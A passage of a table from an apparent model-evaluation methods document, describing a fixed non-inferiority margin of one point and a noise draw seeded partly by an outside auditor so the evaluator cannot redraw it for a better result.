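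| Margin | 1 point, fixed before the test. The new model passes. | The whole interval lies above −1. It would still do so with the correlated prompts, although the claim of an improvement would fail. |
| Noise | Drawn once, with a seed partly supplied by an outside auditor, and published on a date set beforehand. | The evaluator could not redraw the noise or wait for a better result. |
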